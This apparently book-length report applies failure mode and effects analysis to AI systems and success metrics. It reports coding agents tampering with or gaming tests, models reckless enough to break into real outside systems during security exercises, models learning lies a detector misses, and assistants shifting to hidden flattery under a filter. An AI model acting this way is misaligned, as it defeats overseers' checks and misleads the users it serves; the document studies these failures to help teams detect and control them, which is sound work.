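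These results should be read with caution because the hints made cheating easy to discover, another language model judged the behaviour, and there were only four or five runs of each kind. The documents had also made the model somewhat worse in the blackmail scenario before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that training before reinforcement learning can introduce hacking, which reinforcement learning then makes far worse, even in otherwise weak models. It also reports that the hacking carries over to unfamiliar kinds of task.

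Besides using hidden tests, the team should therefore give both the coding agent and its comparison group a few tasks unrelated to code.

### Coding agents that exploit tests

Most evidence on finished coding agents comes from tests in which researchers leave a shortcut available and count how often models take it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. All the tasks had honest solutions. The shortcuts included copying answers from a file meant for the grader and inventing results that an automatic checker would accept.

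| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder tasks had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, and the exploitation rate rose for all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training. R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning, which is a plausible cause of its higher rate, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the table is better evidence of what affects exploitation than of how often today's agents do it.

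Thaman also tried closing the loopholes, mainly by restricting access to files and making the checks stricter. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. An analyst can use the same kind of test to check the cause column, because if removing a supposed cause makes no difference, the row is wrong.

Rates are much higher when a task has no honest solution. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's testing, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives the rates on impossible coding problems:

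| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

These figures don't contradict Thaman's near-zero rates for earlier Claude models, because Thaman's tasks could be solved without cheating and the impossible problems could not. A company whose agents often receive broken or contradictory tests needs both numbers. It also can't rely on instructions to prevent cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6's hacking rate was 31.6 per cent when it was told not to hack, compared with 24.0 per cent without that instruction.

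### Reading a null result

If the behaviour never appears in the test, the team should first check whether the metric rose. If extra training didn't improve the visible score, the team hasn't applied any extra pressure and has learned very little. The prompts in Su's experiment are a similar case, since they described incentives without changing what the agent could do or gain.

The conditions the analyst listed for the row, such as permission to edit the tests, must also have held during the experiment. If the agent might never have tried the trick, the team can add runs with hints that make it easy to find, as Jose and Stastny did. If the agent ignores a trick that would raise its score even when told about it, the null result is much stronger evidence.

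The behaviour may also have appeared without anyone noticing. The team can check this by planting known examples among the results. El and Zou did something similar by having people label 20 messages for each kind of harm. Their automatic check for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten harmful messages, so a low count from it would be weak evidence that the behaviour was rare. Models' written reasoning can help, but in Thaman's tests of models that showed their reasoning, 28 per cent of exploits came with no explicit rationale for the shortcut.

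Finally, the number of trials limits what a zero can show. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is set to 5 per cent, the true rate p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, and an agent that performed 10,000 tasks a day would then misbehave about 100 times. Thaman uses a somewhat more cautious calculation and puts the upper limit for the two Claude models at 1.3 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because several trials came from steps of the same task and may not be independent.

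A useful worksheet entry gives the conditions along with the result. For example, "No stored answers in 300 tasks, at four times the planned training, with the trick mentioned in the prompt" is far more informative to the next analyst than "not observed".

### From the test to deployment

A well-run test can still mislead if the product is later used in situations that the test left out. Anthropic learned this from four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The models didn't try to hide what they had done, and the company found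 no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Such a gap is hard to find in advance, because the tests covered the situation the designers intended, but the harm arose in one they had created by accident.

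The investigation also shows why a team shouldn't accept a model's explanation without testing it. Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It later restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record and edited the evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This technique could also help with ordinary worksheet rows. If changing a supposed cause doesn't change the behaviour, the team should look for another.

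When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, and two newer models in about 30 per cent. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The experiment can't show whether they would behave better with real systems or would wrongly conclude that those were simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

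The incidents aren't clear proof of a metric-driven failure either. Anthropic found no single root cause. The biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests training wasn't directly rewarding it.

Tests often differ from the product in more ordinary ways. Real tasks may be longer. In Thaman's benchmark, exploitation rose sharply once a chain of tasks reached five steps, the first point at which the agent couldn't check its own work against the grader's criteria. Simulated users may accept things that real users wouldn't, or have no way to discover a lie that a real customer would discover at the airport. A product's users, tools and permissions also change after release.

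A team can reduce the problem by listing these differences beside each result and testing the ones that might matter, for example by giving the agent longer tasks or contradictory instructions. It can then release the system to a small group and keep measuring the intended outcome separately. For the coding agent, engineers might review a random sample of its accepted changes a month later, when bugs that no test covered have had time to appear.

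## Scoring the failure modes, and how repeatable the results are

Once a team has traced and tested a system's failure modes, it must decide which to deal with first. It can use the same three ratings as Ford's engineers, but assigning them takes more thought for a trained system, partly because a new system has no record of past failures. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that the analysis becomes speculative without such a record.

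### What the ratings mean for a trained system

Severity describes the worst effect in the trace that is supported by some evidence. The team rates the harm to people and ignores the effect on the metric. The usual scales rate a single failure and don't account for how many people it reaches. A regretted video wastes a few minutes of one person's time, which might rate a 2, but a recommender can show it to millions. The team should record whether a rating covers one person or everyone affected. If a few people suffer far more than the rest, as when a model singles out vulnerable users, the harm to them needs its own row.

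The occurrence rating of a metric-driven failure mode depends mostly on optimisation pressure, whereas for a steering linkage it is roughly a failure rate. If returning stored answers raises a coding agent's score, more training makes the trick more common, and every copy of the trained model can use it. An occurrence rating therefore means little without a note of how much training or selection it assumes. Occurrence also depends on the mix of tasks. If 2 per cent of a company's tasks had no honest solution, an agent that cheated on 45 per cent of those, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and on none of the others would cheat on 0.9 per cent of tasks overall.

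Detection is the easiest rating to get wrong because the dashboard shows success. The detection score should stay at or near 10 until the team has a separate measure of the intended outcome. The team also needs a deadline for detecting the failure. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, note that teams confuse occurrence with detection when they haven't settled what counts as noticing an error in time. A yearly survey would reveal the regretted videos, but only after months of harm.

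Suppose a team gives the stored-answers row a severity of 7. With invented ratings, its risk priority number (RPN) depends on training and controls as follows:

| | Visible tests only (D = 10) | Hidden tests as well (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training (O = 3) | 210 | 63 |
| Four times as much (O = 8) | 560 | 168 |

Teams can borrow definitions for each rank, for example from the scoring criteria in the 2026 revision of ML FMEA, but they should agree on one scale before they start. An occurrence score of 10 means a failure rate of at least 10 per cent on ReliaSoft's sample scale, but more than 5 per cent on the scale hospital physicists use.

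### A worksheet from a clinic

In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) use that hospital scale to score a simple process. A scanner produces an image, an AI system marks organs or possible tumours on it, and doctors interpret the result and choose a treatment. The ratings illustrate the method and aren't based on failure data.

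The table gives seven of the twelve rows. The last column, added here, shows how far each number could move if every rating might be one rank too high or too low.

| Cause | O | S | D | RPN | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | 126–360 |
| Faulty AI output misleads the doctor | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 | 45–210 |
| Doctor's own error in interpretation | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 | 54–200 |
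| Improper input to the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 8–72 |
| Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 9–50 |
| Wrong data format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5–28 |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4–24 |

A non-robust model can give a badly wrong answer after a small change in its input. Mercolli and colleagues give this failure mode a detection score of 10 because a clinic that knows nothing about the model has to assume that a missed tumour could go unnoticed.

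Changing any of the ratings by one rank leaves hardware failure at 24 or less and the non-robust model at 126 or more, so the bottom and top of this ranking stay far apart. The non-robust model also stays first if all three of its ratings drop by one and the other rows don't change.

The order in between changes easily. If the detection rating for faulty AI output goes from 2 to 3, its RPN rises from 120 to 180, and if the rating falls to 1, the RPN drops to 60. Two small changes would also displace the top row, the non-robust model. If its occurrence rating is 2 and the detection rating for faulty AI output is 3, the non-robust model scores 160 and faulty AI output scores 180.

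Deciding which controls to count has a larger effect than any of these. In the first round, the method ignores existing checks, including the doctors' review. Mercolli and colleagues suggest lowering the detection rating in a later round, since a patient receives the wrong treatment only if the output is wrong and the doctors fail to notice. Giving the non-robust model their detection rating of 2 for doctors noticing a faulty output would cut its RPN from 240 to 48 and move it from first place to fourth. The model would be no more reliable, and the clinic would depend on doctors continuing to check its output carefully.

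The ratings are also hard to reconcile across rows. Faulty AI output is rated 6 for occurrence as a cause of misinterpretation, but none of the three causes listed for a faulty prediction is rated above 3. The three causes together would occur more often than any one of them, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

### What goes wrong when ranks are multiplied

The three ratings are ranks, so they put the levels in order but don't measure how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the hospital scale, raising the occurrence rating from 1 to 10 represents at least a 500-fold increase in frequency but multiplies the RPN by only ten.

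Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe several further faults, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, so 88 per cent of the scale is empty. The highest value is 1,000 and the next is 900. Ties are therefore common, and the values 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. For example, in the order S × O × D,

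10 × 2 × 3 = 3 × 4 × 5 = 60.

The first product could describe a rare failure that kills people, and the second a minor annoyance that happens somewhat more often.

The RPN is also unevenly sensitive to small changes, because raising one rating by a point adds the product of the other two. Ratings of 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, with severity first, both give 192. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first but only 24 to the second, even though the first failure is less severe.

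Multiplication also magnifies disagreement between assessors. If one assessor rates all three factors 5, the RPN is 125. Assessors who differ from that by one rank on each factor could get anything from 64 to 216, and a difference of two ranks widens the range to 27 to 343. Emert and colleagues cite a study in which RPNs varied by an order of magnitude even among experienced assessors, and differences of two ranks either way are enough to produce that much variation.

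No threshold for action has a firm basis either. According to *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (2025), a review of hospital care for children and adolescents, studies set the limit for high risk at 65, 150 and 212.5, though they didn't all use the same scales. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026) uses 100, partly to keep the number of failures manageable. That is a reasonable way to plan a team's work, but it doesn't show whether a failure that scores 99 is acceptable.

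### Action priority and severity-first ranking

The 2019 AIAG-VDA handbook replaces the RPN with action-priority tables (AIAG, 2019). The analyst looks up the three ratings in a table to find a priority of high, medium or low. Severity affects the priority most and detection least.

According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the team must act on a high-priority failure or record a strong justification for not acting. It should do one or the other for a medium priority, and need do nothing for a low priority. The table gives different priorities to some failures that have the same RPN. For example, at an RPN of 120, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 is high priority, while one with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10 is low priority.

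Another option is to rank failure modes by severity first and use occurrence to break ties. The older car-industry approach partly did this by requiring attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020).

The next table applies both alternatives to the clinical worksheet. The action-priority tables assume the car industry's scales, so the results are only illustrative.

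| Cause | RPN | Action priority | If occurrence were one rank higher | Severity-first place out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI output misleads the doctor | 120 | High | High | 1 |
| Doctor's own error in interpretation | 120 | Low | High | Joint 2 |
| Non-robust model | 240 | Medium | High | 8 |
| Hardware failure | 5 | Low | Low | 11 |

Action priority is no steadier than the RPN near the boundaries between priority levels. The doctor's error can seriously harm a patient, yet it gets a low priority and requires no action. Raising its occurrence rating by one rank moves it straight to high. The textbook tie also remains, since 10 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4 × 5 are both rated low.

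Severity-first ranking has different weaknesses. Seven of the twelve rows have a severity of 10, so severity alone barely separates the rows. The ranking also depends on how far each failure's effects are traced. The non-robust model comes eighth because its effect column stops at "faulty AI output", which rates an 8, although a missed tumour could harm a patient as badly as a doctor's error.

The low weight on detection is a problem for metric-driven failure modes. With a severity of 4 to 6 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, action priority is low even if detection is 10. A team could therefore ignore a moderately harmful behaviour because it seems rare, even though the team can't detect it and so can't know how often it occurs. A sensible extra rule, which isn't in the handbook, would be to require test evidence for a low occurrence rating whenever detection is 7 or worse.

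Action priority can save work, but only if a team is willing to leave medium priorities alone. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings in which every rank was equally common. About 3,200 had a high priority, while 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more. Adding the medium priorities brought the total to about 5,250, slightly more than the RPN cutoff selected. Real worksheets don't contain every rank equally often, so a company's own figures could be quite different.

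### Triage of agent failures

A company that runs AI agents all day may get more warnings than anyone can read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* proposes sorting them by severity, using four levels from a US military safety standard:

- A catastrophic failure stops automated processing.
- A critical failure goes to a person before anyone relies on the result.
- Staff check a sample of marginal failures from time to time.
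- Software deals with negligible failures.

The researchers, most of whom work for the company Reins AI, tested this on an early-stage auditing system with known defects. The system processed accounts for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of them it made two runs, one on clean documents and one on documents with a planted error. The other 20 had only a clean run, for a total of 220 runs.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the triage sent 243 of them to people, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden files as documents the system should have processed. Each monitor's severity setting largely determined where its findings went, so the reduction mostly reflects those settings. The test didn't show that the 243 findings deserved more attention than the rest.

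The monitors also failed to detect the planted errors, since runs with and without them looked the same. This was partly because the system treated every document as an invoice, which triggered the same warnings whether or not the figures were right. The triage classed those warnings, more than 10,000 in all, as marginal and left them to automatic tracking. It therefore never referred the defect that hid the errors to a person, even though the researchers conclude that such defects need fixing first.

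A severity scale applied to one warning at a time tends to underrate this defect, because misreading a single document does little harm and the serious harm comes from misreading nearly all of them. The full method also includes ratings for probability and exposure (how widely and for how long a failure spreads), which might have raised the defect's priority. The researchers used only severity in the test because they had no deployment data for the other two.

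### Two teams, one process

If FMEA were repeatable, two competent teams would produce similar worksheets for the same process. Shebl and colleagues tested this in 2009 with two teams from different hospitals in one English health-service trust. Each team included staff from several professions and analysed how its hospital prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

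The two teams described the process in similar steps. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their severity, detection and risk priority scores also differed widely, so the teams would have fixed different failures first.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. One team found 17 of the other's 50 failures, or about a third. If it also found a third of all the possible failures, the total would be about 147, and the two lists together contain only 83. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. Some are surely easier than others, which would make the true total higher. But the teams may have worded some shared failures so differently that nobody matched them, which would make the total lower.

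Shebl and colleagues also compared the worksheets with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported type of failure, which neither team had listed. The teams' scores did not correlate significantly with the ratings in the incident reports. The teams gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7, whereas staff who reported similar incidents recorded minor harm or none.

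The mismatch in scores is weaker evidence against the teams than it looks, because staff don't report every incident, 13 is a small number, and the teams rated what could happen while the reports recorded what did. The omitted doses are harder to dismiss. A team working on a success metric is unlikely to do better, since it has to imagine behaviours no one has seen yet, whereas the hospital staff were describing their own daily work.

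Later studies could have added evidence about repeatability, but they often don't record it. In the surface-guided radiotherapy analysis, two physicists first scored the failures separately, so their scores could have been used to test repeatability. The team then discussed the differences until they agreed, but didn't record how large the differences had been.

Running two full teams also takes a lot of staff time, and hospitals struggle to find enough for one. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven because the participants had no time.

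### Language models as a cheaper second team

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried using language models to find failure modes that experts had missed. They studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that outlines organs and tumours on a scan and plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed it twice, listing 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and 290 for a broader range of its uses.

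The physicists and software developers on the team each questioned one of four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however they liked. The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team removed 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses didn't contain. The experts then scored these without looking at the models' ratings.

| Average rating | Language models | Experts |
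|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

Only three of the 79 failure modes had an expert RPN above 125, the limit from one of the earlier studies. All three concerned responsibility for quality checks. Users might skip a check because they thought the software had done it (360), leave it to a colleague (256), or work in a clinic where nobody had the job of checking the outlines (192). Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said that their own procedures made them unlikely.

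The models were more useful for ideas than for scores. Their average RPN was three times the experts', partly because the team kept the higher score whenever two models suggested the same failure. The study has no comparison group, so a fresh human team might have found just as many new failures in the same time. The top new failure closely resembles a missed quality check in an earlier analysis, but Nair and colleagues count it as new because its cause is different. Another team couldn't repeat the exercise exactly because the participants used different prompts and settings.

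For a metric-driven analysis, a team could give several models the completed metric form and ask each for behaviours that would raise the number. A person would still need to check that each suggestion fits the product. Newer models may score failure modes more sensibly than these did, but the team would need to compare their ratings with test results to find out.

### Why teams underrate risks

Two teams can agree and both be too optimistic. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a conference paper by Murphy and Matthews (2026), attributes failed AI risk assessments partly to well-known biases. People expect things to go well, stick too closely to the first estimate they hear, and give too much weight to incidents they remember easily. Employers add to the problem, because a high risk rating can delay a launch or require spending on controls. This account is plausible, but it draws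 on general research into judgement, and the paper doesn't test it on AI teams. It is another reason not to let the person responsible for a metric make the final judgement.

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing intuitive ratings with 64 factors that a team can check. For instance, the team records whether anyone has tested for bias and how often it has occurred, instead of estimating the chance of a biased decision. A rating starts at 1 and rises by about one for each factor that applies, up to 5. A system with many users and very sensitive, valuable data would therefore score at least 4 for the impact of a leak.

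The factors should make ratings easier to audit, but the formula that combines them keeps the old problem and adds a new one:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5).

The framework still multiplies ranks, and if a team rates its controls at 5, the risk is zero, however likely and serious the failure. With a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, lowering the control rating from 5 to 4 raises the risk from 0 to 4. A team that rated its controls at 5 because its dashboard looked good would conclude that its metric-driven failures carried no risk. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

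### What a score may be used for

A score can help a team compare controls for the same process. Emert and colleagues defend this limited use of the RPN in their report on proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. Experts scored 44 failure modes with no check on the individual patient's treatment plan, then scored them again with each of three checks. Checks based on the machine's log files cut the total score by 40.3 per cent, physical measurements by 34.7 per cent, and an independent calculation of the dose by 8.5 per cent.

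Emert and colleagues treat these percentages as comparisons on one scale, not as reductions in the probability of harm. They rely on patterns across many failure modes because the position of any single row is too unstable. Assessors disagree enough that the difference between 34.7 and 40.3 may not be meaningful, though the one between 8.5 and 40.3 probably is. The log files were better for detecting some kinds of failure and the measurements for others, so the report recommends combining the methods.

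Comparisons between teams are much less reliable. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (2026) advises against comparing RPNs across groups that scored separately, even though they attended the same seminar. If one team gives a company's chat assistant an average score of 80 and another gives its recommender 150, the company shouldn't conclude that the assistant is safer.

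Within one team, a few habits make scores more useful. They come from the weaknesses above and not from a published standard:

- Have at least two people score each row alone, and keep their original ratings after the discussion. A gap of three ranks often means that they are picturing different failures.
- Recalculate the ranking with each rating one rank higher and lower, and rely only on the differences that survive.
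- Review every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN or action priority.
- Write the evidence beside each rating, or mark it as a guess.
- Record the amount of training, the tasks and the controls that the ratings assume.

The last of these means a score can go out of date. If the next version of the coding agent trains for twice as long, the team has to rate occurrence again, even if the wording of the row hasn't changed.

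## Choosing controls and checking what they reward

Metric-driven failures can change in response to a control, unlike the corrosion that Ford's engineers coated the steering studs to prevent. Training, staff or users keep pushing the metric up after a team adds the control. Often the control is itself a measurement, which they can learn to satisfy as well.

The table lists five kinds of control, strongest first, from those that remove the cause to those that only reveal the effect. This order doesn't come from an FMEA standard.

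| Control | How it works | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the metric | The harmful behaviour stops scoring well | New data, and results that don't compare with old ones | The new metric has a gap of its own |
| Weaken the optimisation pressure | The system searches less hard for a high score | Some real improvement | The harm needs very little pressure |
| Add a measure the optimiser doesn't see | It reveals when the metric and the outcome part | Separate testing, and models that fail it | Somebody starts training on it |
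| Limit the effect | The behaviour still occurs but does less damage | A slower or less useful product | Exceptions build up until the limit means little |
| Only monitor | People notice the harm and respond | Staff time | Nobody has the authority to act |

A well-designed restriction can still help more than a badly chosen metric. Thaman cut coding agents' exploit rate by nearly 90%, mainly by restricting file access and tightening checks, without retraining any model.

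### Changing the metric

Only changing the metric removes the reward for the behaviour. For example, giving credit for abstaining removes the reward for wild guesses, but only if someone trains or selects models under the new rule.

If no single metric is good enough, a team can use several and have people review what the metrics don't measure. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 American states, that bases its grades mainly on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. It gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish with enough sophisticated words, which no human reader would do. They also quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can choose all the right metrics in advance because nobody can foresee everything users will experience. Reviewers may therefore find failures that aren't on the worksheet. But review is slow, and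 a quota such as fifty cases an hour is itself a metric that rewards reviewers for speed.

### Weakening the pressure

The simplest way to reduce pressure is to stop training early. The team saves copies of the model during training and releases the one that does best on a separate measure of the intended outcome. Stopping early gives up any gains from further training. It also fails when a harmful trick is very easy to learn, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, where harm appeared within a few rounds.

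A penalty for moving far from a trusted model acts throughout training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a small language model using a lie detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies. When the penalty was weak, roughly 90 per cent of the model's answers were lies that the detector missed. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the rate of lying fell towards zero.

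The penalty worked because the starting model was honest. If a company penalised its recommender for departing from last year's click-maximising version, the penalty would preserve that version's failures. Cundy and Gleave also question whether a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, since developers use increasingly weak ones to train reasoning models.

#### Quantilisation

A third way to reduce pressure is to stop taking the highest-scoring option. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of options, such as the patches a trusted programmer might write, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top 10 per cent, or some other fraction q.

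A quantiliser can't pick any option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If P(a) is the base probability of option a, Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability and c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

The average hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times the base cost when choosing from the top 10 per cent, and at most 100 times when choosing from the top 1 per cent.

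Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of the trusted programmer's patches tampers with the tests, and that these patches outscore all the honest ones.

| How the patch is chosen | Chance that it tampers |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10 per cent | 1% |
| At random from the top 1 per cent | 10% |
| The best of 1,000 | 63% |

The guarantee depends on the base distribution, because a limit of ten times the base harm doesn't help if that harm is already intolerable. According to MIRI's summary, quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. If each choice carries a 1 per cent risk of a tampered patch, the chance of at least one tampered patch over 100 independent choices is 63 per cent.

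According to the essay *When to use quantilization*, quantilisation gives the best guarantee when hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not much better. If hidden losses have a limit, a team might as well optimise fully or imitate the base distribution. If hidden effects can be enormous in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee, because selection might discard rare options with great hidden benefits. The essay leaves open whether important real tasks fit the first case.

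### A measure kept out of training

A team can use the same test to validate a model or to train it, with very different results. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer whose training methods produce a model that doesn't do what the developer intends (a misaligned model) 90 per cent of the time. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

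If the developer penalises failure during training, the finished model will pass, but MacDermott expects its chance of being aligned to stay at about 10 per cent, because training would mostly make the tiny change. If the developer instead tests only finished models, discards any that fail and tries another method, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 would pass. A model that passes would then have a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

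MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence is a reasonable test, unless the sentence and the prize are on a poster, because then anyone can look up the translation.

Only 18 models in 100 pass, so the developer would need between five and six training runs on average, which is a lot for an expensive model. The benefit also depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass. MacDermott accepts that if 1 per cent of models are aligned, and these are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes still has only a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that training methods probably succeed or fail together, which makes repeated attempts less useful.

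The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many measures related to alignment. Teams therefore must decide which measures to train on and which to keep in reserve. The reserved measures are most useful if they fail in different ways from those used in training, so a second flattery filter built from the same examples as the first would add little.

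### Limiting the effect, or only monitoring

A team can limit an effect without understanding its cause. It can withdraw an agent's permission to edit tests, require a person to approve payments, or release a new version to 1 per cent of users first. But the incentive remains, so an optimiser will still be rewarded for finding a way round the limit, and users may ask for exceptions.

Monitoring alone suits failures that are mild, easy to reverse and quick to show up. The team should decide beforehand which readings require action and who can switch the feature off. Otherwise it will probably argue about the threshold while the harm continues.

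### A control has its own success metric

The next step, which teams skip most often, is to analyse the control itself. Once a team judges a control by a number, someone or something may start pushing that number in the desired direction, so the control needs its own metric form and worksheet row.

England set targets for emergency waiting times as a control on slow care. Thomas and Uminsky report that some hospitals met them by cancelling scheduled operations to free up staff, making patients wait in queues of ambulances, and putting stretchers in hallways so that they counted as "beds". Anyone who had asked what would improve the waiting-time figure without improving care could have predicted these behaviours.

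#### A filter for flattery

Suppose a chat assistant learns from users' approval and has started to flatter them. The team adds a filter to the training reward to penalise flattering answers.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a real control of this kind. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to give each answer a flattery score S. The adjusted reward was

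R − λS,

where R is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the best of up to 32 answers. Under the original reward, choosing from more answers made the comments follow the user's opinion more closely. Under the adjusted reward, it made them follow it less.

That is encouraging, but choosing among 32 answers applies only light pressure, and the language model never trained against the probe. Papadatos and Freedman also left the trade-off between control and performance for later work. Full training against the probe could produce kinds of flattery that a filter doesn't detect. In the invented example below, a user asks about a weak business plan and the filter subtracts 4 points from any answer it flags.

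| Answer | Average approval | Chance of a flag | Average score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 5 | 5% | 4.8 |
| Open flattery: "This is brilliant" | 8 | 95% | 4.2 |
| Hidden flattery: discusses only the plan's strengths | 7 | 10% | 6.6 |

Adding the filter changes the highest-scoring behaviour from open flattery to hidden flattery. If training moves the assistant from one to the other, the share of flagged answers falls from 95 to 10 per cent. The problem then looks nearly solved on the dashboard, even though users still don't hear what is wrong with their plans.

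A bigger penalty hardly helps. For honest criticism to beat hidden flattery, the penalty p must satisfy

5 − 0.05p > 7 − 0.10p,

which requires p to exceed 40. A better filter is more practical. With the original penalty, honesty wins once the filter catches more than 55 per cent of hidden flattery, at least until training finds another variety.

The filter's own row might read as follows.

| Column | Entry |
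|---|---|
| Metric | Share of answers that the filter flags |
| Intended outcome | Users hear about serious flaws in their plans |
| Failure mode | The assistant flatters users by leaving out bad news |
| Cause | The filter learned from examples of open praise |
| Effect | Users act on weak plans, and the team believes it has fixed the problem |
| Test | Submit the same plan as the user's own and as a rival's, and compare the flaws mentioned |

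The test doesn't require anyone to recognise flattery. If the assistant finds five flaws in a plan presented as a rival's and one in the same plan presented as the user's, its answer depends on whose plan it is. The team should keep this comparison out of training.

#### What happens when a detector joins the training

Cundy and Gleave's experiment shows how far a control's apparent strength can mislead. Their simulated raters valued an undetected lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a lie picked at random is worth on average

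2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This is less than 1, the value of telling the truth, whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies, so a detector that catches 60 per cent looks more than good enough.

Models trained by reinforcement learning with detectors that caught less than about 70 per cent of lies ended up lying in more than 85 per cent of their answers. They learned to tell the lies that the detectors missed. With a detector that caught 95 per cent, one trained model lied in only 8 per cent of its answers.

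The training method also mattered. When models learned from a fixed set of paired answers instead of trying out their own, they lied less than 25 per cent of the time with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, training that involves less exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. They used a single dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may need fewer examples to find a detector's gaps, although detectors also tend to work better on them.

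### Whether training away problems hides them

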